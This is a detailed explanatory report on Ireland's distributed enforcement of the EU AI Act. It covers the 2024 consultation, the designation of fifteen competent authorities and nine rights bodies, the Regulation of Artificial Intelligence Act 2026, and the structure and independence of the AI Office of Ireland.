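# Ireland's distributed enforcement of the EU AI Act and the AI Office of Ireland

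## What the EU AI Act asks of each country, and Ireland's 2024 consultation

Ireland enforces the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, through existing public bodies. Fifteen of them, including the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission, apply the Act in their own fields, and a small statutory body, the AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann), coordinates them. The Government calls this a distributed model. Its legal basis is the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (the 2026 Act), which became law on 21 July 2026. The Office was established ten days later, and by early August it had a chairwoman and a board, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

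Many of the rules these bodies are meant to enforce do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin explained in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the amendments moved the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. As of December 2026, Ireland has its law and its coordinating office, but the largest block of rules will not apply for another year.

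### The Act and its risk categories

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties it imposes depend on the harm an AI system's use could do. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a digest for members of the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament), sets out the categories. The Act originally banned eight practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material was added on 2 December 2026.

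High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict duties, such as risk assessment, technical documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and border control. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I), such as a medical device. Chatbots are subject to a lighter duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI, such as spam filters, is subject to few duties or none. The duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, and to a lesser degree on deployers, the organisations that use it.

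An EU regulation binds people in every member state directly, without a national statute, so a company that sells a recruitment tool in Ireland will owe the AI Act's duties from the day they apply. But the regulation does not supply an Irish inspector with legal powers or an Irish procedure for imposing a fine. Lynch and Davis wrote of the 2026 Act, when it was still a Bill, that it created no new obligations for companies, only the bodies, powers and penalties to enforce obligations already in Irish law. The ministry in charge, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (now Enterprise, Tourism and Employment), had made the same distinction in its *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Department told respondents that member states would have no discretion over how to interpret the rules. Ireland could choose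 little beyond who would enforce the AI Act and with what resources.

### What a state must set up

The core requirement, in *Article 70* of the European Commission's consolidated text, is that each state must name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. Both must act independently and impartially.

A market surveillance authority checks systems that are already on the market or in use. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to it.

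Some high-risk AI systems need an outside assessment before sale, which specialist organisations carry out rather than the state. A notifying authority approves these organisations and then monitors them. Under *Article 28*, in the European Commission's edition, the officials who assess an applicant may not also decide whether to approve it, and the authority may not sell consultancy or do the organisations' assessment work itself.

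One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single point of contact, through which the Commission, other states and the public can reach the country's authorities. Article 70 also requires "adequate technical, financial and human resources", including permanent staff who between them understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. States must review those needs every year and report on them to the Commission every two years. But the article sets no figure for "adequate", and the only follow-up it provides for is discussion by the member states in the European AI Board, which can make recommendations.

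Article 99 also requires states to set rules for effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, within the Act's ceilings. Article 77 requires them to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which then gain certain powers to access information.

Countries had to name their rights bodies first, by 2 November 2024. They then had until 2 August 2025 to designate authorities and contact points and set penalty rules. Many missed the second date. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). In June 2026 artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that follows the law's implementation, found the choice of authorities clear in nine countries, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Ireland designated its first authorities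 and a contact point days before the deadline, but did not set penalties until the 2026 Act, almost a year late.

### What stays in Brussels

National authorities enforce only part of the Act. According to Marcelin, member states supervise most AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. These are large models that can perform many tasks and that other companies build into their own products. The Commission supervises them through its European AI Office, which is separate from the AI Office of Ireland.

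This matters more for Ireland than for most countries because so many technology companies run their European business from Dublin. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base generally leads cross-border cases. This "one-stop shop" has made the Irish Data Protection Commission the lead regulator for several of the largest firms. The AI Act gives Ireland no such role for general-purpose models, so the European Commission handles breaches of those rules, even by a developer with its EU headquarters in Dublin.

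If an Irish firm licenses another company's model and builds a tool for sorting job applications, the tool is a high-risk system under Annex III. An Irish authority supervises the tool, while the Commission supervises the model. If the model's developer sold the tool itself, the European AI Office would supervise it, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave that office exclusive competence over systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the model. The office also has exclusive competence over AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and national authorities still supervise unrelated organisations that only use such systems. An Irish authority that suspects a breach within the European AI Office's competence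 can send it a reasoned request through the single point of contact. The European office must answer within four months, but it may refuse to act if it gives reasons.

### One agency, many regulators, or a mixture

Within these limits, states may appoint "any kind of public entity" (*Recital 153*, European Commission edition), and Article 70 lets them divide the work among several.

Spain went furthest towards a single body. Lynch and Davis note that it was the first member state to set up a dedicated agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which acts as market surveillance authority and contact point and is also tasked with supporting small companies and start-ups. Other countries gave the contact role to existing bodies. The Commission lists Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection centre and Lithuania's communications regulator.

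A new agency can collect scarce technical staff in one place and give companies a single point of contact, but it has to learn about credit scoring, medical devices and railway signalling, or borrow people who know these fields. Existing regulators have that knowledge and a working relationship with the companies, but each would need its own AI experts, and two of them may read the same provision differently. A pure single agency is also not quite what the Act provides for, since, as Marcelin points out, a separate authority may do the checking for financial institutions or law enforcement.

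### The consultation of May to July 2024

The Department opened its consultation on 21 May 2024, the day the EU formally adopted the Act, and closed it on 16 July. In its first question, it described the options as ranging from a centralised model to a distributed, sector-based one, and said the latter might give better access to sectoral expertise but be harder to coordinate. Three more questions covered overlaps with other EU law, Ireland's standing as a digital economy and the national AI strategy.

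The Department's *Summary report of Submissions received in response to Public consultation* lists 62 submissions. Many came from businesses, including Microsoft, IBM, LinkedIn, Mastercard and Workday, and from employers' groups and consultancies. Trade unions, several universities, one political party (the Social Democrats) and a few private individuals also responded. One individual's only comment was that he worried about jobs. The list includes four regulators that later became competent authorities (the Central Bank, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the communications regulator ComReg and the Health and Safety Authority), but not the Data Protection Commission.

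The Department found no clear consensus on the main question. Many respondents suggested a "hybrid", in which a central coordinating body would work alongside sectoral authorities to combine central oversight with specialist knowledge. The summary gives no numbers for any position, so it is unclear how many respondents "many" refers to. Respondents also said that any design would need enough money and expertise, clear roles, a way for authorities to share information, and accessible complaint and redress mechanisms for individuals.

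The submissions, which the Department published separately as *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, show that "hybrid" could mean different things. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, which speaks for US companies in the country, thought a centralised authority would have less sectoral expertise and take considerable time and resources to establish. It thought a decentralised system would need more work on coordination, transparency and legal clarity. As a compromise, it suggested a "hub-and-spoke" model in which one market surveillance authority, the hub, would hold the powers and the sectoral bodies would advise it. This is close to the reverse of what Ireland eventually built. Brightbeam, an Irish AI consultancy, wanted a central authority to handle supervision and enforcement so that every sector would face the same standard.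 The authority would gain sectoral knowledge by consulting industry groups, and small firms would have a direct channel to it.

### ICCL's proposal

The most detailed case for a strong central authority came from a human rights organisation, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). Its *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024), signed by senior fellow Kris Shrishak, began by arguing that Ireland was losing its credibility as the EU's major technology regulator because of its "lethargic" enforcement of the GDPR, and that the AI Act was a chance to start again.

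Its structure was part distributed and part centralised, with the line drawn by type of system:

- For Annex I products, the market surveillance authorities that already covered those products would take on the AI Act as well.
- For prohibited practices and Annex III systems, one central and coordinating authority "such as the Data Protection Commission" would be the market surveillance authority.
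- Two exceptions would apply to the central authority's remit. Where a sector already had a market surveillance authority, that body would keep the work. For financial services, including credit assessment, the Central Bank or the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman could do it.

ICCL also wanted the central authority to employ enough technical experts to support the other regulators and the fundamental rights bodies. Any of these bodies could also call on a pool of independent technical, legal and rights experts, chosen transparently and with no conflicts of interest with the supervised companies. ICCL wanted national law to give authorities an explicit legal basis for exchanging information. It also proposed an advisory forum that would include civil society, trade unions and people affected by AI, such as teachers and actors. Staff for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes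 in which companies test new systems, should come from a separate unit so that the sandboxes did not take staff away from enforcement.

ICCL put forward the Data Protection Commission as an example of a central authority, even though the GDPR enforcement it called lethargic was largely the Commission's own. It seems to have expected better enforcement to come less from the structure than from an "investigative and sceptical" culture and budgets to match. The American Chamber, by contrast, asked the Government to give all regulators statutory duties focused on competitiveness, growth and innovation. Both wanted well-resourced regulators with technical skill and could accept some mixture of central and sectoral bodies, but they disagreed about what the regulators should aim for, which no choice of structure would settle.

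Ireland followed ICCL's recommendation to leave products to existing authorities, but did not adopt its proposal for a central enforcer for prohibited and Annex III systems. The coordinating office Ireland later created has a different role.

### The nine fundamental rights bodies

The Government met its first deadline under the Act while the larger choice was still open. In the Department's *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*, the junior minister Dara Calleary named nine bodies under Article 77:

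- An Coimisiún Toghcháin (the Electoral Commission)
- Coimisiún na Meán
- the Data Protection Commission
- the Environmental Protection Agency
- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC)
- the Ombudsman
- the Ombudsman for Children
- the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces

Being on the list gave the nine bodies access, from 2 August 2026, to information for their existing mandates. For example, if the Ombudsman for Children suspects that a school admissions system discriminates, it can seek the records that the Act requires the system's provider to keep. The list gave the nine no new tasks and did not make them competent authorities, although the Data Protection Commission and Coimisiún na Meán have since become competent authorities by a separate decision.

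The Digital Omnibus changed how rights bodies obtain those records. Under the original *Article 77*, which the European Commission's site still displays, a rights body could request documentation on Annex III systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It must now ask the market surveillance authority, which has to provide the material without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain it from the company. Requests are no longer limited to Annex III systems, and rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly. If the documents are not enough to determine whether an infringement of rights has occurred, the body can make a reasoned request for technical testing of a high-risk system, which the market surveillance authority must then organise with the body's close involvement.

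It is uncertain how much use the nine can make of this. They have little documentation to request for now, because providers of Annex III systems do not have to produce the full high-risk documentation until December 2027. IHREC called itself an Article 77 body by definition in its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules*. In its later *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, it sought changes to EU guidance so that equality and human rights bodies could obtain, understand and use the documents promptly. The lack of resources is a clearer problem. When ICCL surveyed the nine in 2025, seven replied, and none of those had received any resources for the role, as the Law Society of Ireland reported in *More resources needed for AI regulators*. Some had already heard that the Government did not intend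 to provide any.

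## The 2025 decisions and the fifteen authorities

On 4 March 2025, the Government settled the question the consultation had left open by approving a recommendation from Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, that Ireland adopt a distributed model. It named eight existing bodies as competent authorities: the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) and six bodies that already check product safety, including the Health and Safety Authority and the Health Products Regulatory Authority. A later decision would add more authorities and a "lead regulator" to coordinate them.

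The ministers gave their reasons in the Department's *Ministers Burke and Smyth welcome government approval of roadmap* (2025). They said the model would build on the sectoral regulators' knowledge, and Burke promised a "well-resourced" implementation. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, said that using established authorities would make compliance easier for businesses and that good regulation would help Ireland attract investment. Her point about compliance is convincing for a medical device maker, which keeps the regulator it knows, but less convincing for a software company that sells to banks, hospitals and employers and may now have to deal with three regulators.

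The Government had little to decide for most of the eight. Under Article 74(3) of the AI Act, the authority that already checks a product listed in Annex I also oversees the AI inside it, unless the state chooses otherwise. The Department's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), its outline of the later Bill, explained that Ireland kept this default. It added that Ireland had no central body for market surveillance because different government departments were already responsible for product rules. Article 74(6) likewise names the financial supervisor as the authority for AI in financial services.

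The harder choices concerned the rest of Annex III, such as recruitment and public utilities, and the practices that the AI Act bans. The March list did not show who would enforce the bans. In a letter to Burke on 3 July 2025, published as *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions* (2025), ICCL said it was concerned about TikTok's recommender systems. It said it could not file a complaint when penalties became available on 2 August unless the State had named an authority to receive it.

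### From eight bodies to fifteen

The Government was by then working on two legal measures, which the law firm Arthur Cox described in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Department would first designate the authorities through a statutory instrument, a set of rules that a minister can make without a new act of parliament. A Bill would follow, with publication planned for early 2026.

Mondaq's *Irish government publishes general scheme of AI bill* dates the Government's second decision to 22 July 2025. The decision added five market surveillance authorities: the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the Health Service Executive (HSE), the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC).

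Burke signed the instrument three days later, and it appeared in the official gazette on 29 July, four days before the EU deadline. Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025, the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025*, gave legal effect to the March list. It also designated four notifying authorities and made Burke, as Minister for Enterprise, the single point of contact. But it left out the five bodies added that week, and none of its designations referred to the prohibited practices. It therefore met the AI Act's minimum of one authority of each kind, though ICCL still had no authority to send its complaint to.

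The Department made the public announcement on 16 September in *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025). Burke confirmed "the designation of 15 National Competent Authorities", and Smyth welcomed them to a committee that would prepare the new system. The announcement also replaced March's "lead regulator" with a National AI Office, due by 2 August 2026, which would coordinate the authorities and help them obtain technical expertise. The Department stated the principle behind the model more precisely than before, requiring any new regulatory function to match an existing policy remit and fit inside an existing regulatory structure.

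The Department also said that Ireland was one of the first six member states to designate its authorities. This is plausible but hard to check, because the Commission had not yet published a list of authorities, only of contact points, as Kroet reported in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance* (2025). That list had seven countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission later marked Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as still awaiting a final national decision. Ireland was certainly among the early states. However, only ten of its fifteen authorities had a legal designation in September 2025. The law firm Matheson noted in *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight* that the amendment for the other five was still in preparation.

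That amendment came the following summer. The *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), Statutory Instrument 405 of 2026, designates "further bodies" as market surveillance authorities, presumably the five from July 2025. Its number directly follows that of the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026), which the Department dates to 31 July, so Burke probably made the Regulations at about the same time.

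The delay mattered in practice because the Oireachtas tied the powers in the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) to these designations. Under section 2, a body is a "relevant market surveillance authority" only if the 2025 instrument, as amended, designates it. Without the amendment, the WRC could not have used those powers against an unlawful recruitment system.

### Who supervises what

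The table combines the 2025 instrument with the division of work in the Department's General Scheme. An asterisk marks the four notifying authorities. Annex I points refer to Section A as it stood in 2025.

| Authority | Field | Basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Central Bank of Ireland | Regulated financial services, including prohibited practices there | Article 74(6); Annex III, point 5 |
| Coimisiún na Meán | Online platforms, television and radio: transparency duties and some prohibited practices | Articles 5 and 50 |
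| Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg)* | Radio equipment; digital infrastructure | Annex I, point 6; Annex III, point 2 |
| Commission for Railway Regulation | Cableways | Annex I, point 8 |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | Annex III, point 2 |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Toys; protective equipment and gas appliances for the home | Annex I, points 2, 9 and 10 |
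| Data Protection Commission | Law enforcement, migration, justice and elections; some prohibited practices and other parts of Annex III | Article 74(8); Article 5; Annex III |
| Health and Safety Authority | Machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres; non-domestic protective equipment and gas appliances | Annex I, points 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority* | Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics | Annex I, points 11 and 12 |
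| Health Service Executive | Essential public health services and emergency triage | Annex III, point 5 |
| Marine Survey Office | Recreational craft and personal watercraft | Annex I, point 3 |
| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* | Approval of assessment organisations for seven product groups; first single point of contact | Articles 28 and 70; Annex I, points 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 |
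| Minister for Transport* | Approval of assessment organisations for recreational craft and cableways | Article 28; Annex I, points 3 and 8 |
| National Transport Authority | Road traffic | Annex III, point 2 |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Recruitment and employment; emotion recognition at work | Annex III, point 4; Article 5(1)(f) |

Published counts of the authorities differ. The 2025 instrument covers ten bodies, and Lynch and Davis treat nine of them as market surveillance authorities: the six product regulators, the Central Bank, the DPC and the Minister for Enterprise. The tenth, the Minister for Transport, is only a notifying authority. The five additions bring the total to fifteen.

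Including the Minister for Enterprise among the nine requires some interpretation. The instrument calls the Minister a "national competent authority" without specifying which kind, but it also makes the Minister the single point of contact, a role that Article 70 gives to a market surveillance authority. Some sources avoid the problem by leaving out both ministers, which gives thirteen authorities. Mondaq's *Ireland publishes blueprint for national AI enforcement* uses that figure, which matches the General Scheme, where the Department counts six product regulators and seven other bodies. ComReg is in both of the Department's lists but counts once.

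Responsibility for the prohibited practices went to four bodies: the Central Bank, Coimisiún na Meán, the DPC and the WRC. Under this division, Coimisiún na Meán was the natural body to handle ICCL's complaint about TikTok. But since the Digital Omnibus, the European AI Office would probably handle it, because TikTok is a very large platform. The Omnibus has also reduced the Health and Safety Authority's share of the work. According to Lynch and Davis, the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery that contains AI.

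The HSE runs Ireland's public health service, so it may have to check triage systems that its own staff use, although the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to be impartial. Education is also a high-risk field under Annex III, but the Department's scheme does not name an authority for it. It may fall within the "certain parts" of Annex III that the scheme gives to the DPC, but a parent who wanted to complain about a school admissions system could not have worked that out from the scheme.

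### One bank, two systems

A bank in Dublin might use one AI system to score loan applicants and another to rank job applicants. Both would be high-risk under Annex III, the first under point 5 (access to essential services such as credit) and the second under point 4 (employment). When the postponed rules take effect in December 2027, the bank would have duties as a deployer of each.

Article 74(6) makes the financial supervisor responsible where a regulated financial institution sells or uses a high-risk system in direct connection with financial services. Deciding whom to lend to is part of providing a loan, so the Central Bank supervises the credit system.

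Article 74(6) does not apply to a bank's recruitment system, because hiring staff is not a financial service. The system instead comes under the general designation for employment, which belongs to the WRC. The bank therefore has different regulators for the systems it uses with customers and job applicants, even if it bought both from the same supplier.

A good argument for this split is that each body already has relevant expertise. The Central Bank examines how lenders judge borrowers, so it can tell whether an odd-looking variable is a reasonable sign of credit risk. The WRC decides discrimination cases and can recognise an unlawful selection criterion. But both need staff who can test a statistical model for bias, and they follow different procedures, since the Central Bank keeps its own system of sanctions under the Central Bank Act 1942.

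The DPC also supervises how both systems process personal data under the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect people. This authority is separate from the DPC's designation under the AI Act and already applies. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination can bring an equality claim to the WRC, which would then be dealing with the same system in two capacities. A rejected borrower can also go to the WRC, because Irish equality law covers services such as credit, or can complain about the bank to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman. IHREC, as a fundamental rights body, can ask the Central Bank or the WRC for documents about either system.

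Up to five public bodies could therefore examine the credit system. They would be considering different legal questions, such as whether there was a data protection breach or discrimination, but would need much of the same evidence. Central Bank staff have a statutory duty of secrecy, and the Department proposed changing the 1942 Act to let the Bank share confidential information with the other AI Act authorities. The 2026 Act amends the section concerned.

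Some cases will be harder to place than these two. If the bank monitors its traders for misconduct and uses the results in their annual appraisals, the system has a direct connection with financial services and is also a tool for managing workers. Suppliers may cause difficulty too, because the Department's General Scheme limited the Central Bank's role to regulated financial firms. The Central Bank could examine how a lender used a credit system, but it is less clear who would act against an unregulated software company that had built it badly.

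### Money and staff

The 2025 decisions gave existing bodies new work, but none of the seven rights bodies that replied to ICCL's July 2025 survey had received extra resources, according to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*. The other two, An Coimisiún Toghcháin and the DPC, did not reply. Kris Shrishak of ICCL said the role required deep technical knowledge of AI, which he understood only the DPC to have, and that the others might struggle to train staff who already had full workloads.

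ICCL was campaigning for more funding, but the seven answers came from the bodies themselves. The survey provides little information about the fifteen competent authorities, only two of which are also rights bodies. Neither Irish Legal News nor the Law Society of Ireland reported a reply from the Government.

In October 2025, IHREC asked a parliamentary committee for ring-fenced funding over several years, as reported in the Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent*. In 2026 it called again for the nine bodies to be properly resourced, in *Commission urges legislators to seize critical opportunity to promote effective regulation*. In April 2026, the Ombudsman for Children asked for access to the planned AI Office's technical expertise and for explicit provision in the Bill for additional resources, in the *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section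 9 of the 2026 Act requires the Office to help "competent authorities" obtain expertise, but seven of the nine rights bodies, including the Ombudsman for Children, are not competent authorities.

The DPC got more money, but much less than it wanted. In June 2025 it said it needed additional funds for its new tasks, including the AI Act, as Kroet reported in *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role* (2025). It asked for another €10 million, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). The DPC had 280 staff and spent €29.4 million a year on all its work, and it pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone. In the 2026 budget the Government increased its funding by 10.2 per cent and gave it 24 more staff, according to Irish Legal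 News' *Justice allocated €6.2bn in Budget 2026*. Based on the €29.4 million figure, the increase would be about €3 million, to cover data protection as well as AI.

The Department's General Scheme included a levy to fund the competent authorities' work under the new law, but the 2026 Act does not. The authorities must therefore rely on their existing income and what they can obtain in each year's budget. This is easier for the Central Bank, which recovers most of the cost of supervision from the firms it regulates, than for the WRC, which depends on public money.

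## From a planned office to the AI Office of Ireland

In the autumn of 2025 the National AI Office was still only a project inside the Department. Joe O'Brien, ICCL's executive director, told the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the office should be an independent body with a dedicated budget and a commissioner. According to the Law Society Gazette, he also asked for a public register of every algorithmic system that public bodies use, and for clarity about how the State decides to use them. IHREC told the same committee that an "anti-regulation discourse" threatened to strip away fundamental rights for corporate profits.

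In July 2025 Naoise Ó Cearúil, a TD (member of the Dáil, the lower house) for Fianna Fáil, one of the governing parties, introduced a Bill to create a similar body, the National Artificial Intelligence Office. It would have independently overseen high-risk systems and enforced the rules, according to Fianna Fáil's *Deputy Naoise Ó Cearúil introduces Bill to establish National Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The Government wanted an office that would coordinate its existing regulators rather than act as a regulator itself.

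### The General Scheme and the committees

The Department moved partway towards ICCL's position in the General Scheme it published on 4 February 2026. The Scheme proposed an independent statutory body, the AI Office of Ireland, under the Department's remit.

The Scheme would also have made the Office a market surveillance authority. The law firm William Fry, in *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026), explained that the Department treated this as a technical step. The Office needed that status to serve as the single point of contact, but it would have had no sector to supervise.

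A different committee, the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, scrutinised the Scheme before the Government turned it into a Bill. It held public hearings on 4 February, 15 April, 6 May and 13 May, and invited written submissions. Lynch and Davis record that the committee had to examine a second scheme on data at the same time, because Burke intended to merge the two into one Bill. The published Bill left out the data provisions.

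The AI committee returned to the question of independence in a second interim report on 9 June, which made 39 recommendations and called for the Office to sit outside any government department, according to a secondary account, Foxxe Labs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). If that account is accurate, a committee that included government members endorsed ICCL's central demand ten days before the Bill appeared.

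### A month in the Oireachtas

The Government published the Bill on 19 June. The Dáil held its general debate on 24 June and completed the remaining stages on 30 June, and the Seanad, the upper house, took up the Bill the next day, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July, 32 days after publication.

TDs started the debate without the enterprise committee's scrutiny report, which was still unpublished on 23 June. Lynch and Davis, the parliamentary researchers who briefed them, also ran short of time and could not compare other countries' arrangements in as much detail as they had planned.

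Niamh Smyth opened the debate for the Government and presented the Bill as essential to protecting citizens while supporting innovation, as The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026) reported. Rose Conway-Walsh of Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, supported it with conditions. In her speech, archived in VideoParlament's *Rose Conway-Walsh* (2026), she said the Office would be effective only if it had enough independence, staff and money. She wanted a board with expertise in human rights, equality law and trade union matters as well as computer science. She also said the State's use and promotion of AI must not conflict with its duty to regulate it. She was closer to the Government on small businesses, and warned against adding to their paperwork.

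Paul Murphy of People Before Profit, a left-wing party, opposed the whole approach. During the debate on amendments, he argued that the Office was subordinate to the Department and that its location showed that the Government saw AI as an enterprise issue. He said that AI was doing more harm than good and that the State was proposing to promote it. He also complained, according to VideoParlament's *Paul Murphy*, that the Government had squeezed the debate into two hours when it should have been held in committee. Some of the amendments before the Dáil dealt with the Office's independence, and Murphy expected the minister to reject them all.

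No amendments passed, so the final text is identical to the Bill as published, which Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) called somewhat unusual. It is unclear whether the scrutiny report came out before the final votes, but it cannot have changed the wording. Ministers answered the criticism as they had from the start, by saying that the Office would be a separate statutory body. Burke had called it a "strong, independent institution" when the Government approved the Bill.

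The Government had reasons to hurry. Without penalty rules, regulators still could not fine anyone for the practices the EU had banned in February 2025. Ireland also took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in July and would have chaired meetings on European AI policy without a working AI law of its own.

But the speed caused problems. Section 59 of the 2026 Act, for example, is out of date because it follows the original Article 77 procedure for document requests by fundamental rights bodies, which the Digital Omnibus replaced in the same month. The practical harm is probably small because EU law takes precedence. The Department acknowledged the wider problem in *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), where it promised further legislation in the autumn to deal with the Omnibus and other requirements.

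### What the Office does

The Oireachtas set out the Office's main functions in section 9. The Office coordinates the competent authorities "to encourage consistent implementation", helps them share information, and supports their joint investigations. It also gives them access to technical and legal expertise. It promotes AI innovation and literacy, raises public awareness of the rights and duties in the AI Act, and advises the Minister on request.

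Other sections add more specific tasks. The Office replaced the Minister as single point of contact and must set up a cooperation forum for the competent authorities. The fifteen authorities already had a joint body, the National AI Implementation Committee, which *Ready set regulate Irelands new national AI office and competent authorities* (Technology's Legal Edge, September 2025) described. The forum gives this kind of meeting a basis in statute, but section 45, which creates it, is a single sentence that does not specify how often the forum meets, who chairs it or whether it can take decisions.

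The Office must also keep an AI register, which is mostly a record of prohibited practices found in Ireland, serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and other incidents that companies or authorities must report. The only systems it lists without a prohibited practice or incident are high-risk ones in critical infrastructure (such as software that helps run the electricity grid), which the AI Act leaves to national registers. It is therefore very different from the register that ICCL requested. A council could spend years using an algorithm to allocate housing without appearing in it. The Office must keep the register "secure and accessible", but the section does not specify who must have access.

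Regulators must send the Office much of the information it needs for this work. They must give it copies of their annual reports to the Commission and of serious incident notifications, and tell it when they allow a high-risk system onto the market before the usual assessment. If three regulators each receive a report about the same supplier's software, the Office may be the only body that sees all three.

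Section 46 also allows the Office to run regulatory sandboxes. If a sandbox involves personal data, the Data Protection Commission must take part in supervising it. The Minister can make regulations for sandboxes, including on guidelines that the Office would issue to other authorities. This is the closest the Oireachtas came to letting the Office write rules for regulators, and it applies only to sandboxes.

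The Government gives more weight to promoting AI than the 2026 Act does. The Department says one of the Office's four main tasks is to "drive AI innovation and adoption", whereas section 9 refers to innovation and literacy but not to adoption. Someone can be literate about AI and still decide not to use it, but an office with a mission to increase adoption would count that as a failure. Conway-Walsh's worry about a conflict of roles would be more serious if the Office could impose fines. Since it investigates no one, the likelier problem is that sandboxes and publicity will compete for staff time with the slower work of coordinating fifteen authorities.

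Dropping the market surveillance designation made the Office's role clearer but created a legal problem. William Fry pointed out that Ireland would not comply with Article 70(2) of the AI Act unless its contact point had that designation. The Minister can fix this without a new Act by amending the statutory instrument that lists the authorities. The problem remains unless the July 2026 amendment to that instrument covered the Office. The consequences are modest, because the Commission can write to the Office whatever its legal status. But Article 70's requirement that competent authorities act independently does not clearly cover an Office that is not a competent authority, so its independence would depend on Irish law alone.

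### The chief executive and the board

The first chief executive is Paul Byrne, previously executive director of education, innovation and artificial intelligence at the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. Earlier he worked at CORU, which regulates health and social care professionals, and at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, now one of the fifteen authorities. He is also president of an international association of professional regulators and sits on a World Health Organization expert group on AI. He has worked more in regulation than in technology, which suits a job that consists largely of persuading other regulators.

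A board of seven oversees the Office. Its chairwoman, Mary Doyle, is a former deputy secretary general, the second-highest rank in an Irish government department. The other six, according to the Department's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026), are:

- Deirdre Ahern, professor of law at Trinity College Dublin
- Michelle Kearney, a Department official who led the work of setting up the Office
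- Siobhan Noble, chief data and AI officer of a financial services company
- Donal Rooney, an accountant and former finance chief
- Alessandra Sala, senior director of AI and data science at a digital media company
- Alan Smeaton, emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University

Conway-Walsh got part of what she had asked for. The board is strong in computer science and law, and Doyle and Rooney serve on charity boards. However, none of the published biographies mentions a trade union background or a specialism in equality law. Two members work for companies that may use AI systems supervised by Irish authorities. Section 23 requires them to declare any material interest in a matter and leave the meeting while the board discusses it.

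### How independent is the Office?

Section 9(5) makes the Office "independent in the performance of its functions", subject to the Act. Two other provisions limit that independence.

Section 9(2) requires the Office to have regard to the policies and objectives of the Government and of any minister, where they affect its work. This means the Office must consider them but can depart from a policy if it has a reason. The duty has no exceptions and applies to coordination as much as to promoting innovation.

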